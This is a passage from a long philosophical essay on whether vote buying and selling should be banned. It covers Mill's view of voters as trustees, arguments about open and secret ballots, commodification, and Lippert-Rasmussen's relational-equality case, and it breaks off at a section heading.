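The philosopher John Stuart Mill made this argument in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), while opposing the secret ballot. He rejected the view of many reformers of his day that the vote is a right, because he thought nobody can have a moral right to power over other people. In his view, anyone who has such power holds it as a public trust and must use it for the good of others, not for private gain. Voters help decide which laws other people must obey, so Mill concluded that they are trustees.

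Mill thought vote selling showed what was wrong with calling the vote a right. A man may do as he likes with his house or his government bonds. If his vote belonged to him in the same way, Mill asked, how could anyone blame him for selling it? Mill compared the voter to a juryman, whose personal wishes should have nothing to do with his verdict. By contrast, a member of a private club can please himself when he votes on whether to admit someone, because he is only saying whether he wants that person's company.

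Mill accepted that people need votes partly to protect themselves from bad treatment. But he thought a voter must also try to protect everyone else from it, and must vote as if the decision were his alone. Under this rule, the voter who sold her vote for 80 cents could not justify the sale by saying that her vote would probably change nothing. If she were deciding alone, she would be taking 80 cents to impose a loss of $1 billion on her fellow citizens.

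Her sale had a 1 in 1,250 chance of causing that loss, and people have duties to avoid much smaller risks to others. Mill's premise is therefore plausible even in a large electorate, where she does not decide alone and a single vote may seem too weak to count as power over others.

The trust argument does not depend on political equality. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill says he would give extra votes to better-educated people. These people would have the same duty as other voters not to sell their votes.

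### Should voters have to show their votes?

Mill argued that if the public is entitled to a citizen's honest vote, it is also entitled to know how he voted. He thought secrecy taught voters that they could use their votes as they pleased, and made them more likely to vote selfishly. Women could not vote, but he thought a man's wife and daughters should be able to find out, for example, whether he had supported tougher penalties for men who beat their wives.

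Mill had once favoured the secret ballot, and he still thought it would have been useful thirty years earlier, when landlords and employers told many people how to vote. By 1861 he opposed it because he believed that their power was fading in England and that voters' own selfishness was the greater danger. He took the growth of bribery as a sign of voters' independence, presumably because a landlord who can command a vote has no need to buy it. He still accepted the secret ballot in places where a powerful few could coerce large numbers of voters.

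Britain adopted the secret ballot in 1872 anyway. In 1990, Geoffrey Brennan (not the Jason Brennan who defends vote markets) and Philip Pettit revived Mill's case in *Unveiling the Vote*, which distinguishes two ideals of voting. Under the preference ideal, people vote for the result they want most, all things considered, while under the judgement ideal they vote for the result they think best for everyone.

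Brennan and Pettit argue that large elections give people little reason to follow the preference ideal. They imagine a middle-class American who would be $12,000 better off under George Bush than under Michael Dukakis. If he has a 1 in 12,000 chance of deciding the election, his expected financial gain from voting for Bush is only one dollar. His friends' good opinion may matter much more to him than that, and if they admire concern for the poor, he may vote for Dukakis.

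Brennan and Pettit want to use voters' desire for approval. A person who has to explain his vote to many different people can't just say that it suits him. He needs reasons they could share, and the easiest way to have such reasons is to vote for what he believes is good for the country. Brennan and Pettit would therefore let several voters into the polling station together and have them walk to different booths for different candidates. Officials would keep no record of who voted for whom, but nobody could be sure of hiding a vote from friends. Voters could not ask for secrecy, because they might choose it to avoid having to defend their votes. Teorell and colleagues (2016) mention other recent critics of the secret ballot who echo Mill.

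The obvious objection is that open voting would also let a buyer see how people voted. Brennan and Pettit reply that in a large electorate, a politician would have to buy too many votes at too high a price. This seems too optimistic. Votes can sell for far less than their combined value, and a candidate needs to buy only enough of them to overcome her opponent's lead. Brennan and Pettit admit that secrecy gives some protection against intimidation that open voting can't, and they would keep it where intimidation is a serious problem, as it was in Northern Ireland when they wrote. Another problem is that strangers would rarely bother to find out how someone had voted, but relatives, neighbours and employers might, and they are best placed to apply pressure.

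Mill recognised some of the danger in letting bribers see how people vote. He opposed letting people fill in their voting papers at home, because a briber could "behold with his own eyes his bargain fulfilled." At a public polling place, honest people would be watching too, but if the vote is open, the briber can still check that he got the vote he paid for.

The trust argument does not require open voting. Jurors hold a public trust, and courts keep their deliberations private partly to protect them from outsiders who might bribe or threaten them. Someone who agrees with Mill that voters are trustees can therefore support the secret ballot as a way to help voters carry out their trust honestly.

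### Does a voter own her vote?

Sandel (2012), in *The moral limits of markets*, gives a modern version of Mill's claim. He treats voting as a civic duty and writes that "civic duties should not be regarded as private property" (quoted in City Ethics, *Summer Reading*). Separately, he thinks that putting a price on a vote expresses the wrong attitude to voting.

In his Oxford lectures, Sandel compares voting with military service. During the American Civil War, a man drafted by the Union could hire a substitute, and later he could pay the government $300, about a labourer's yearly wage, to be excused. Both the drafted man and his substitute might prefer the exchange. But if every citizen owes the country service, neither was entitled to trade the obligation away.

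Satz objects to Sandel's general approach in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, saying that concerns about corruption offer little guidance on where to use markets. This is a fair complaint about many goods, since calling something a civic duty doesn't explain why it is one. For votes, however, Mill explains that the duty exists because voters have power over other people.

Satz claims that vote sellers do not fully own what they sell, and she connects this to the purpose of voting, which is to combine citizens' individual views about what society should do. She says little about what partial ownership involves, but in a remark about schools she describes parents as trustees for their children, which helps explain it. A father may choose his daughter's school without explaining himself to anyone, but he abuses that freedom if he takes $1,000 from a headmaster to send her to a worse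 one.

This example also answers Freiman's argument from voter liberty. People often have discretion because someone has to decide and outside interference would make things worse, but it does not follow that they may sell their decisions.

Ownership may be irrelevant. Like the guitarist in Umbers's comparison, Mary sold Natalie a performance rather than an asset. The father also remained his daughter's guardian throughout. If Mary did wrong, she misused a power, and the argument works only if she failed to perform a duty.

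### Is there a duty to vote for the common good?

As a case for a ban, the corruption argument has three premises:

- Voters have a duty to vote for what they believe will promote the common good.
- People who sell their votes breach that duty.
- The state should forbid them to breach it in this way.

Most critics begin by pointing out that the law lets people vote selfishly and that many do. The United States Supreme Court has called personal benefit a reputable basis for a vote. But people have many moral duties that no law enforces, and selfish voting may be less common than it seems. Brennan and Pettit cite Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet's finding that American voters judged governments by the national economy and hardly at all by their own finances. Many voters apparently behave as if they had a duty to other people, though this does not prove that they have one.

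A better objection is that selfish votes may add up to a good result. If everyone votes for their own interests, the option that benefits more people will win. But the winners can gain far less than the losers lose. If 51 residents of a village would each gain $10 from a proposal and 49 would each lose $1,000, selfish voting would pass it, and the village would lose $49,000 to gain $510. It is hard to believe that the 51 have no duty to consider their neighbours.

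This does not establish a duty as strict as Mill's. A disabled man who votes for better disability benefits is not abusing his power, since his welfare is part of the common good and he may know more about it than anyone else. *The Ethics of Voting* notes that it is unclear what "the common good" consists of. A more modest duty would let voters give some extra weight to their own interests, as long as they did not impose serious and unjustified losses on others. Only some vote sales would breach this duty.

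Even if we reject the duty altogether, vote sales can still do harm. Under the preference ideal, a vote should show which result the voter wants. Sarah wanted Britain to stay in the European Union but took £100 to vote Leave, so her ballot recorded a preference she didn't have. Someone who thinks democracy is only a way of turning people's interests into policy can object that Sarah's sale misreports her interests and that rich buyers would have too much influence. Sandel therefore goes too far when he says that this view of democracy leaves no good reason to prohibit vote sales.

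### When the vote would have been the same

Jason Brennan agrees with much of Mill's view. He does not think citizens have a duty to vote, because one vote does so little to preserve democracy. But he thinks that if they do vote, they must have good evidence that their choice will promote the common good. He argues that people may buy and sell votes as long as the seller doesn't violate this duty. *The Ethics of Voting* calls this a restricted defence of vote markets. An unrestricted defence would let the buyer direct the vote however he pleased.

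Suppose Ruth has studied the two candidates for sheriff and has good evidence that only one is honest. She would rather stay at home, but a neighbour gives her $50 to vote for the honest candidate. On Jason Brennan's view, Ruth does nothing wrong, because she votes as a conscientious citizen should. Lippert-Rasmussen leaves open how to assess voters who support the result they think best but do so only for a reward.

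Brooks objects that a voter's reasons should not include payment. He also doubts that many people could take the money and still make up their own minds.

The first objection seems too strong, because people often receive money for performing public duties. Courts pay jurors, and most countries pay their legislators. Mill thought members of Parliament should receive at most compensation for lost time or money, not a salary, but few people would now call a legislator corrupt for accepting a salary.

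The second objection is better. A juror gets the same fee whatever the verdict, while Ruth gets her $50 only if she votes for one candidate. If she learned on her way to the polls that the candidate had been stealing from the county, the $50 would give her a reason to ignore the news. Her neighbour's offer gives her a conflict of interest, and a careful trustee would avoid one even if she felt sure of her own judgment.

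Still, a conflict of interest creates only a risk of a bad decision. If Ruth hears nothing new and votes as she would have anyway, it is hard to say that she has let anyone down. Jason Brennan's defence therefore succeeds against the claim that every sale breaches the duty to vote for the common good, but it does not justify Sarah's vote for a result she thought was worse.

### From a breach of trust to a ban

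Someone who votes out of spite also breaches Mill's duty, but hardly anyone thinks the police should arrest him. To enforce a general law against voting for bad reasons, officials would have to find out what voters were thinking, and a government could use such a law against its opponents.

A ban on sales avoids this problem because people can see payments. Brooks describes buyers who give the voter half a banknote, or one shoe from a pair, before the election and the other half afterwards. A court can establish that this happened without asking what the voter believed about the candidates. Similarly, the law against bribing judges punishes judges for taking money, not for every bad motive.

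An act should not be a crime just because it is easy to identify. The ban would also prohibit Ruth's $50, and a defender of markets might say that the state should punish only the sales that breach a duty. Somin distrusts officials to pick out the good payments, which is a reason to ban them all. But his argument depends on most buyers wanting something other than the common good. That is likely, but the trust argument does not show it.

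The argument also gives more reason to punish buyers than sellers, because a candidate can persuade a thousand people to misuse their votes, while each seller misuses only one. Mill directed most of his anger at candidates. He thought that when rich men compete to spend money on winning a seat, voters conclude that the seat is a private prize and see no reason to behave better themselves. He wanted to ban candidates from spending more than £50 or £100 of their own money, and to make each new member declare on oath or on his honour that he had obeyed the limit. Those who lied would face the penalties for perjury. He thought politicians in both parties had never seriously tried to stop bribery, because expensive elections kept poorer rivals out of Parliament.

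### A $500 bribe and a $500 tax cut

The Patriot Post (2024) credits the law professor Pamela Karlan with the remark that politicians may buy votes wholesale but not retail. Sandel draws the same contrast and asks why it is disreputable to sell a vote to a party boss for $500 but respectable to vote for a $500 tax cut. If voters are trustees, they seem to be using a public power to make money in both cases.

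Brooks reports that Lippert-Rasmussen, in a 2011 article, also found it hard to see a substantial difference between vote buying and election promises. Lippert-Rasmussen noted that a sale binds both sides while a campaign promise binds only the candidate, but he argued that anyone who condemns vote buying for producing inequality should, for consistency, also reject promises that produce it.

Critics have a reply to each of the usual ways of telling the two apart:

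| Proposed difference | Reply |
|---|---|
| The tax cut comes from public funds. | Sandel thinks this makes it worse, since a briber at least spends private money. |
| The candidate may not deliver the tax cut. | Sandel answers that a 50% chance of $500 is worth $250, and is no easier to justify. |
| The promise is public and open to everyone. | Sandel points out that many promises favour particular groups, and that a legal vote market would be public too. |
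| A legislature has to approve the tax cut. | Brooks answers that proper procedures do not make it acceptable to win votes in this way. |

These replies are less convincing when we consider the differences together. A candidate for mayor might promise $500 back to each of the town's 10,000 taxpayers. The plan would cost $5 million, and her opponent can ask which schools she will close to pay for it. People who would lose from the plan can argue and vote against it. A voter who thinks the town's taxes are too high can support it as good policy for everyone, so she can accept the offer and still do her duty as a trustee. The party boss's $500 gives her no information about how his candidate would govern, and she keeps it however badly the candidate governs.

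A bribe is also a much stronger temptation than a promised tax cut. A voter will get the tax cut if the candidate wins, however she voted. If she has a 1 in 12,000 chance of deciding the election, a promise of $500 gives her, if she is selfish, about four cents' worth of reason to support the candidate. A $500 bribe from a buyer who can check her ballot gives her the full $500 worth. Sandel discounts the promise for the chance that the candidate will break it, but not for the much greater chance that one vote will make no difference. Brooks denies that the incentives differ, on the grounds that a person can collect either reward without voting for the candidate, but this is true of a bribe only if the buyer can't check how she voted.

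Some promises are still hard to distinguish from bribes. Brennan and Pettit imagine a party that offers to halve the taxes of everyone whose name begins with A to M. The offer is public, the other party can criticise it, and the money comes from common funds. But nobody could honestly defend the offer as good for the country, and a voter called Adams who supported the party for the money would be misusing his vote much as Sarah did. Anyone who accepts the trust argument therefore has to condemn some legal campaign promises.

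Banning such promises would be unwise. Voters need to know what candidates intend to do, and real promises are rarely as blatant as this one. Brooks observes that one person may respond to a tax cut because he has always believed in low taxes, and another because he wants the cash. A court could not easily tell these voters apart or decide which promises were meant for which voter. Brooks concludes that only the public can protect itself against such promises.

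## The degradation argument: what a price does to the meaning of voting

Ruth, who took $50 to vote for the only honest candidate for sheriff, cast the vote she thought best for her county. Some critics would still object because she accepted a price for it. The degradation argument claims both that selling a vote expresses the wrong attitude to voting and that a market in votes would in time change how citizens value voting, including those who never sold theirs.

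Lippert-Rasmussen mentions a case that separates the two, in which a country legalises vote sales but nobody trades. No sales would occur to change anyone's attitudes, but someone who cares about what laws express might still object to the permission itself because they think it reflects a mistaken view of how citizens should relate to one another. Lippert-Rasmussen, who cares less about what laws express, thinks legalisation might not be wrong in this admittedly unrealistic case.

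### Different ways of valuing things

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people should value different goods in different ways, not just to different degrees. Someone who breaks a cup can replace it with another just as good, but someone who thinks of a friend that way has misunderstood friendship. Anderson thinks people can value many goods properly only in suitable social settings, which markets may damage. Luke Semrau (2017), in *A Mistake in the Commodification Debate*, quotes her test, under which the state has a case for restricting trade in a good if the restriction gives people more significant opportunities to value different goods in different ways, or more power to value them in ways they endorse on reflection.

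Dagan and Fisher (2011), in *Rights for Sale*, quote Anderson's description of market dealings as impersonal, self-interested and oriented to "exit" rather than "voice". A customer who dislikes a baker's bread can go elsewhere without explaining why, but a citizen who dislikes a law usually can't leave the country, so she has to argue and vote. If votes were for sale, a buyer with enough money wouldn't need to persuade anyone. On Anderson's view, a vote market would be objectionable because it would bring market habits into one of the main places where people need a voice.

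For Anderson, a good becomes a commodity when market norms alone govern how people produce, exchange and enjoy it, so payment does not always degrade it. Legislators draw salaries, but other norms still govern their work. Even Natalie's $100 to Mary is a doubtful case of commodification, since Natalie was an activist paying a friend to support a cause. A company that buys 500,001 votes from strangers at 80 cents each is a much clearer case. Anderson's view is therefore a better objection to a large market in votes than to every sale.

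The law professor Margaret Jane Radin used the term "market-inalienability" in 1987 for the status of things that people may give away but may not sell. She was concerned with what makes someone the person she is, and according to Dagan and Fisher, she included politics, work, religion and family. The danger is that people who learn to think of these things in terms of money will end up with a poorer understanding of themselves.

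Votes only partly fit Radin's category. Mary may vote the Democratic ticket as a favour, but she may not hand Natalie a blank ballot, even as a gift. Radin also accepts that a thing can have both a price and a personal meaning. A house has a market value, but its owner may still be attached to it beyond its price. A voter who knows that her vote would fetch $60 could presumably still care about it too, so we need a further reason to think the price would do damage.

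### Voting as a sign of membership

In 1994, the law professors Pamela Karlan and Cass Sunstein suggested that trade in votes would leave people unable to express commitment to their political community by voting. This is the meaning objection on Lippert-Rasmussen's list. The loss would affect all voters, whether or not they sold their votes.

Karlan later wrote that the right to vote "serves a powerful expressive function", in a passage that Dagan and Fisher quote. Communities use the right to vote to mark who is a full member. This helps explain why people who lack the vote care so much about getting it, even though one vote hardly ever changes a result.

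Paying for votes might spoil the meaning of voting in the way that selling medals would spoil the meaning of a medal. People admire a soldier's medal because the army awards it for courage. If the army also sold the medal for $60, wearing one would prove very little, even for soldiers who had earned theirs. Similarly, a long queue outside a polling station now suggests that many people care how their country is governed. If half the people in the queue had come to earn $60, an onlooker could not tell them from the others.

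But a price might also make an unpaid vote more expressive. In a country where votes sold for $60, a woman who refused every offer would give up $60 to vote as she thought right. Economists call this a costly signal, an act that shows commitment because an uncommitted person would be unlikely to bear the cost. In many places, volunteer firefighters work alongside paid ones without losing people's respect.

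She can send this signal only if other people know that she refused. If sales were private, her vote would look like everybody else's. If officials registered every sale, as in Holbo's scheme, her neighbours might be able to check that she had not sold. Karlan and Sunstein's objection is therefore strongest against a market in which sales are hard to see.

Selling a vote can be a political statement. During the 2000 presidential election, more than 15,000 Americans registered to offer their votes for sale on the website voteauction.com, and several states took legal action against it. One participant said that votes were already being sold in private, through lobbyists, and that selling one openly would make this a little more obvious. This protest expressed more interest in public life than not voting does.

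### Can a society change what money means?

Brennan and Jaworski, who hold that people may sell whatever they may give away, have a general reply to objections of this kind. They call an objection "semiotic" if it condemns a trade only for what it communicates, not for any harm, exploitation or violation of rights. Their article *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (2015) rejects all such objections on the grounds that societies create the meanings of money and markets and can change them.

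As evidence, Brennan and Jaworski note that people have attached very different meanings to the same kind of trade. Somin repeats several of their examples in Cato Unbound. For centuries, many people thought that paying teachers debased knowledge. Many Americans in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries opposed life insurance for children because it seemed to treat a child as a financial asset, and in the 1920s and 1930s some called parking meters un-American. Few people now find any of these insulting. In a 2015 book excerpt on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Brennan and Jaworski add that they are calling only the meaning people attach to market exchanges a social construct, not morality itself.

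Brennan and Jaworski then argue that if people die because a society regards selling a kidney as degrading, the society has a strong reason to change that convention. They add that an individual whose society keeps the convention "may conscientiously choose to reject the code of meaning".

This is a good reply to someone whose only objection to kidney sales is that they look disrespectful. It is weaker for votes, for two reasons. The first is that the taboo on selling votes seems to do much less harm than the taboo on selling kidneys, since nobody dies because they couldn't buy a vote. The taboo stops Mary from earning $100, and it may stop some minorities from getting results they care about intensely, but there is little reason to expect an ordinary vote market to deliver those results reliably. Brennan and Jaworski judge a convention by whether it blocks useful trades, so they need a separate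 argument that vote sales are useful before they can ask anyone to revise this one.

The second reason is that a vote, unlike a kidney, has its function only by convention. A cross on a piece of paper helps choose a government only because a community treats it as a citizen's choice. If people came to see ballots as bids, officials could still count them and declare a winner, but the winner would find it harder to claim public support, and the losers might have less reason to accept the result. A change in the meaning of a vote could therefore affect what elections are for, whereas people lost nothing they needed when they stopped seeing parking meters as un-American.

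Brennan and Jaworski could answer that communities have more than one way to show consent to a government. Ancient Athens filled many offices by lottery and still regarded itself as a democracy. A society could perhaps trade votes and express its approval of governments in some other way, though it would have to establish that practice first. A few payments between friends would hardly make the existing practice collapse. The fact that voting is a convention is a reason to be careful about large vote markets, but it gives no separate reason to object to Mary.

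### Objections that do not depend on symbols

Some critics reply that Brennan and Jaworski have refuted the wrong argument. Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, agrees with them about symbols but thinks some acts are disrespectful whatever they symbolise. He argues that even in a society where people took cruelty to mothers as a sign of noble independence, a man who told a cruel joke at his mother's expense would still disrespect her. Layman thinks someone who objects to auctioning children for adoption may similarly be objecting that the buyer treats a price as an appropriate way to decide who gets a child.

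Layman does not try to show that any particular objection of this kind succeeds. To use one against vote sales, a critic would have to explain how a vote should be treated instead. Mill would answer that a voter should cast it according to her honest judgment about the public good. But then the seller acts wrongly because she breaks a trust, and it adds little to say that she also expresses the wrong attitude.

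In *Can't Buy Me Love*, Sparks argues that buying something shows a preference for it over the alternatives, and that no society could change this meaning. Some of those alternatives are never for sale. Admiration, for example, is a response to qualities a person finds admirable, so no one can admire someone else just for pay. When Brennan and Jaworski sold acknowledgements in their book, Sparks thought he would rather have one he had earned by giving useful comments.

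Sparks applies this to a politician who keeps buying elections. She could have tried to win people's approval, but she chose to buy something that only resembles it. A voter who sells her only vote has none left to give, whereas an author can sell one acknowledgement and give away another. Sparks accepts paying people to turn out, because they still choose the candidate themselves. He objects to paying them to vote for a particular candidate, even when buyer and seller both have good reason to think that candidate is the best one, as in Ruth's case.

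The politician might answer that she does care about approval, but would rather be certain of winning. Sparks grants that this may be true of her. But he thinks a society that allows such sales shows too little regard for real approval if allowing them makes it harder to give and receive, even if a particular sale does no damage. Similarly, someone who tosses a bowling ball out of a fourth-floor window shows disregard for the people below even if it hits no one.

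Sparks's argument works well for Sarah, whose ballot suggested support for leaving the European Union that she did not feel. It works less well for Ruth, who approved of the honest candidate before anyone offered her money. The $50 only got her to the polls. Nobody can buy approval, but a vote is an act, and people can be paid to do things they already think right. Unpaid votes are also an unreliable sign of approval, since many people vote for a candidate they dislike to keep out one they dislike more.

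Jonker (2019), in *The Meaning of a Market and the Meaning of "Meaning"*, doubts that any objection based purely on expression can succeed. He relies on the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between two kinds of meaning. Smoke on the horizon means fire because fire causes smoke, regardless of what people agree. It may also mean war if people have agreed to use it as a signal, and they can change that meaning.

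Widespread vote selling might mean that citizens have stopped caring about politics, in the way that smoke means fire. Adopting a new convention couldn't change that, but the indifference would be the bad thing, and the sales would only be evidence of it. If selling a vote instead insults one's fellow citizens because of a convention, Brennan and Jaworski can recommend changing the convention. Jonker thinks Sparks faces the same dilemma, because what people buy is at most evidence of what they prefer.

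Jonker thinks many objections that critics frame in terms of meaning are plausible when restated as complaints about what markets cause or reveal, so he doesn't conclude that vote markets are harmless. He also warns that if trade is a form of expression, its defenders can claim free speech protection for it. The voteauction.com participant who called selling a vote a political statement could have used that defence.

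David Dick says in *Impure Semiotic Objections to Markets* that the most compelling objections, and the ones critics have actually made, are "impure", meaning that the message a market sends causes or constitutes some further wrong. In *Markets with Limits* (2022), James Stacey Taylor goes further and argues that there is reason to believe nobody has ever condemned a trade solely for what it communicates. If Dick and Taylor are right, Brennan and Jaworski's reply is sound but applies to few of the objections critics have made.

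Karlan and Sunstein's objection can be restated as a fear that a market in votes would deprive citizens of a way to show commitment to one another. That would be a real loss to anyone who valued it, but whether it would happen is a factual question.

### Does payment drive out civic motives?

The best-known evidence comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents often arrived late to collect their children. Satz (2019), in *Do Markets Drive Out Traditional Values?*, reports that when six centres introduced a fine, lateness doubled and stayed high after they dropped the fine three months later. One plausible explanation is that parents had felt obliged not to take advantage of the staff, and that the fine turned lateness into something they could buy.

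The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found a similar effect in Switzerland in 1993, when they surveyed 305 residents of an area that the authorities were considering for a nuclear waste facility. They first asked whether people would accept the facility in their community, and 50.8% said yes. They then asked the same people whether they would accept it if every resident received compensation of about $2,200 to $6,500 a year, and support fell to 24.6%. Standard economic theory predicts that compensation would increase support. Satz suggests that the residents may have felt that someone was trying to bribe them.

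The Haifa parents accepted a price and seem to have stopped feeling an obligation, whereas many of the Swiss residents rejected the money, which suggests that their sense of civic duty was intact and the offer offended it. If voters reacted like the Swiss, many would refuse to sell, and a vote market might stay small. If they reacted like the parents, people who now vote conscientiously might start to think that anyone may ignore the duty for the right price. The Swiss survey recorded only what people said about a hypothetical payment, while the Haifa parents changed what they did.

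In experimental work on turnout published in 2013, the political scientist Costas Panagopoulos found that Americans who were offered substantial payments to vote, for whichever candidate they chose, were more likely to turn out. Large enough payments evidently don't discourage voting on balance, but higher turnout doesn't prove that civic motives have survived.

Suppose 500 people in a town vote out of duty. The town starts paying every voter $50, which attracts 150 new voters, but 100 of the original 500 come to see voting as a job and would no longer do it unpaid. Turnout rises to 650, but only 400 people still vote out of duty, so if the payments stopped, turnout would fall below its original level. To detect this change, researchers would have to keep measuring turnout after the payments ended, as the Haifa study did with lateness.

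Payments for turnout are also poor evidence about payments for a particular choice. Someone paid to turn out has as much reason as before to learn about the candidates, but someone paid to support one of them has no use for the information. Karlan and Sunstein feared that a vote market would reduce interest in public affairs, and this may be how it would happen.

The effect might be modest, because one vote is so unlikely to decide an election that people already have little self-interested reason to study the candidates. Those who study them mostly do it from curiosity or conscience, and they may be the least willing to sell. The first to sell would probably be people who gave the candidates little thought anyway.

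However, a democracy depends heavily on the people who do pay attention, and it has no good substitute for their sense of duty. Satz makes a similar point about employment. A contract can't specify exactly how hard someone must work, so employers have to rely partly on honesty and a work ethic. Likewise, no law could specify how carefully a citizen must think before voting, and nobody could check, so even a small decline in conscientious voting might be hard to repair.

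Dagan and Fisher point out that putting a price on something sometimes makes people value it more. They give the example of housework, which people underrate because nobody pays for it. A citizen who thought her vote worthless might reconsider if someone offered her $60. But if the market price were only 80 cents, she would be more likely to conclude that her vote hardly mattered.

Buyers' attitudes might change too. Karlan, quoted in Jacoby's *What makes vote buying wrong*, suggests that a candidate who has paid a voter may believe she has met her responsibility to him and feel less of a continuing duty to represent him. Similarly, the Haifa parents seem to have felt that once they had paid the fine, they owed the staff nothing more. The voter has some protection because he will have another vote at the next election, but a candidate who expects to buy that vote too has little reason to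 worry about how he would otherwise use it.

Satz cautions that payment does not always crowd out other motives. The effect may depend largely on whether people see the money as compensation for their time, like a juror's fee, or as the price of a decision, which is what a vote buyer pays.

Even good evidence that vote sales weaken civic motives would not settle whether to ban them. Semrau argues that critics of markets often show that the transactions are bad and then assume that the state should stop them, without asking what would happen otherwise. A ban that pushed sales underground might leave voters just as cynical, and less able to tell who had sold. But legalising sales to test this would be risky, because bringing back the ban might not restore the old attitudes. The Haifa parents kept arriving late after the fine was removed, although six day-care centres are weak evidence of how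 a whole electorate would behave.

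## The argument from relating to one another as equals

Lippert-Rasmussen thinks vote markets would be wrong even if they did none of the harm that other critics fear. His reason is that people who trade votes fail to live up to relational equality, the ideal that people relate to one another as equals rather than as superiors and inferiors. He argues for this with a story about a camping trip.

### Fishing rods or bows

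In his example, three people called Seller, Upright and Buyer are camping in the wilderness and can't leave until the end of the summer. They have the materials to make fishing rods or bows and arrows, but not both, so they must all live on fish or all live on meat. Seller and Upright want fishing rods, and Buyer wants bows. They agree to vote and follow the majority. Someone on the winning side will hold the camp's only gun and enforce the result.

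Buyer expects to lose, so he offers Seller a small sum to vote for bows. Seller would rather have bows and the money than fishing rods alone, so he accepts, and bows win by two votes to one.

Lippert-Rasmussen expects readers to feel that this vote gives Upright no duty to accept the result and gives nobody a right to force it on him. Upright might still have another reason to go along, for instance if resisting would do far more harm than hunting.

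None of the five standard objections has to apply here. Seller may be richer than Upright, and Buyer poorer. Seller may understand exactly what he is doing, and Buyer may sincerely believe that meat would be better for everyone. All three may care about the camp as much as before and still see voting as a mark of membership. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that if the sale still seems wrong, we should accept whatever best explains why.

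Upright's complaint may be partly that Buyer, with two of the three votes, has made the decision alone. That is a complaint about domination, and it does not depend on why Seller voted as he did. But one person's control cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose the camp has five members, two of whom want bows, and one of those two pays a third camper to switch. Bows win by three votes to two, although the buyer controls only two votes and needs his ally's to win. The two campers who still want fishing rods seem to have much the same complaint as Upright.

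### Two questions and one ballot

Lippert-Rasmussen's own explanation uses the distinction he illustrated with the case of Sarah, who wanted Britain to stay in the European Union but would vote Leave for £100. All the campers vote on the same question of what tools the camp should make. Each camper also decides individually what to do on the day of the vote, and here their options differ, because only Seller can choose to vote for bows and be paid for it.

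Seller ranks fishing rods first on the question of what the camp should make, but on his private question he ranks voting for bows and taking the money first. When he votes for bows, he gives his answer to the private question as if it were his answer to the camp's. He could honestly say that he voted for bows but would much rather the camp made fishing rods. Lippert-Rasmussen likens voting this way to answering a question by saying what the audience wants to hear.

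This matters to Upright because the vote was supposed to settle a disagreement about tools. A fair way to settle it would give each camper's opinion on tools an equal chance to affect the result. Two of the three campers thought the camp should make fishing rods, but Upright must now obey the opposite decision because the other two used their equal say for private gain.

Buyer also fails to treat Seller's opinion as he should. Lippert-Rasmussen compares two ways of responding to a colleague who is angry about a broken promise. One person notes that she will be less willing to do him favours and plans around it, while another sees that she has a legitimate complaint and apologises. Buyer is like the first person, since he takes account of Seller's opinion only because it affects what he has to pay. He respects Seller as the owner of a vote, because he makes an offer rather than a threat, but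 he doesn't want Seller's opinion to count equally with his own.

Freiman objects that critics of vote markets assume the controversial view that citizens must not use their votes for economic gain. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that he needs only the much weaker premise that a voter must not vote against his own answer to the question on the ballot, whatever his reasons for that answer. If Seller wants fishing rods only because he loves fish, he may vote for them. Someone who rejects Mill's duty to vote for the common good could accept this premise.

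Another challenge is that how much money Seller has might itself be a matter for the whole camp. If all three campers think they should be equally well off, and Seller is the worst off, the payment brings about something they all want. Lippert-Rasmussen answers that Seller is still using his vote to get something for himself rather than to give his view on which tools to make. The campers could have voted on the payment, but they did not.

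### Equal in what respect?

Lippert-Rasmussen connects this complaint to a general account of why democracy matters. In *The Pecking Order*, a short essay about his book of the same name, Niko Kolodny (2024) writes that people are drawn to democracy partly because it helps citizens relate to one another as equals. He thinks many other justifications of democracy overlook this simple idea or describe it in the wrong terms. In the book, Kolodny (2023) also uses the concern that nobody should stand above or below anyone else to explain what is wrong with paternalism and corruption.

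His account of democracy has two main steps. First, people who have continuing relations with one another have reason to avoid being one another's superiors or inferiors, even when doing so brings no further benefit. Second, governments back their decisions with force, so an equal opportunity to influence those decisions is an especially important part of being equals.

This does not explain what is wrong with a market in which everyone has the same opportunity to buy and sell votes. Kolodny thought such markets inappropriate, but he suggested that the reason might have nothing to do with social equality. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks equality can explain what is wrong with them, once we say in what respect citizens should be equals. Some inequalities, such as differences in skill at Scrabble, are not objectionable. He argues that in politics citizens should relate as equals in their capacity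 as people with views about what to do together.

He finds support in Elizabeth Anderson's ideal of democracy as open discussion among equals, who owe one another a respectful hearing. Buyer could argue that meat is more nourishing, and Upright could answer him. But the payment to Seller is no reason for the camp to make bows, so it gives Upright no argument to hear or answer.

A defender of the sale might say that Upright has no complaint if he could have bought Seller's vote just as easily. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that treating people as equals requires more than not treating them as inferiors. He imagines two people who are unsure whether all human beings have equal worth. Each avoids treating the other as an inferior, just in case, but neither would publicly defend the view that they are equals. Vote traders with equal opportunities may similarly avoid claiming that their own opinions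 matter more, without giving anyone's opinion the weight it deserves.

The comparison is imperfect, because vote traders might sincerely declare that everyone's opinion matters equally. But even if everyone starts with equal opportunity, one voter can end up deciding for everybody, as in Casella and Turban's model.

Lippert-Rasmussen argues that citizens should respect one another as people with opinions, not as owners of votes, because ownership would be a poor basis for equal votes. People own different amounts and have different stakes in the future, so on that basis it would be natural to give less weight to the votes of people who will die soon. By contrast, a person either has an opinion on a question or does not. But people hold opinions with very different degrees of conviction, which weakens this argument. Freiman wants a vote market precisely because equal votes do not reflect these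 differences.

Lippert-Rasmussen also considers a society that gives more weight to the votes of people it judges politically competent. A defender of this system could object when an incompetent citizen buys a competent one's vote, because the buyer fails to defer to a superior. The similarity to Upright's complaint raises the suspicion that his complaint was never about equality. Lippert-Rasmussen answers that his view favours relating as equals and the other does not. The two views differ on how much each opinion should count, but on both, a ballot should express the voter's opinion. Much of the argument's force seems to come from this shared idea, so Kolodny may have been right to look for a reason that does not depend on equality.

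### Trades that equals could make

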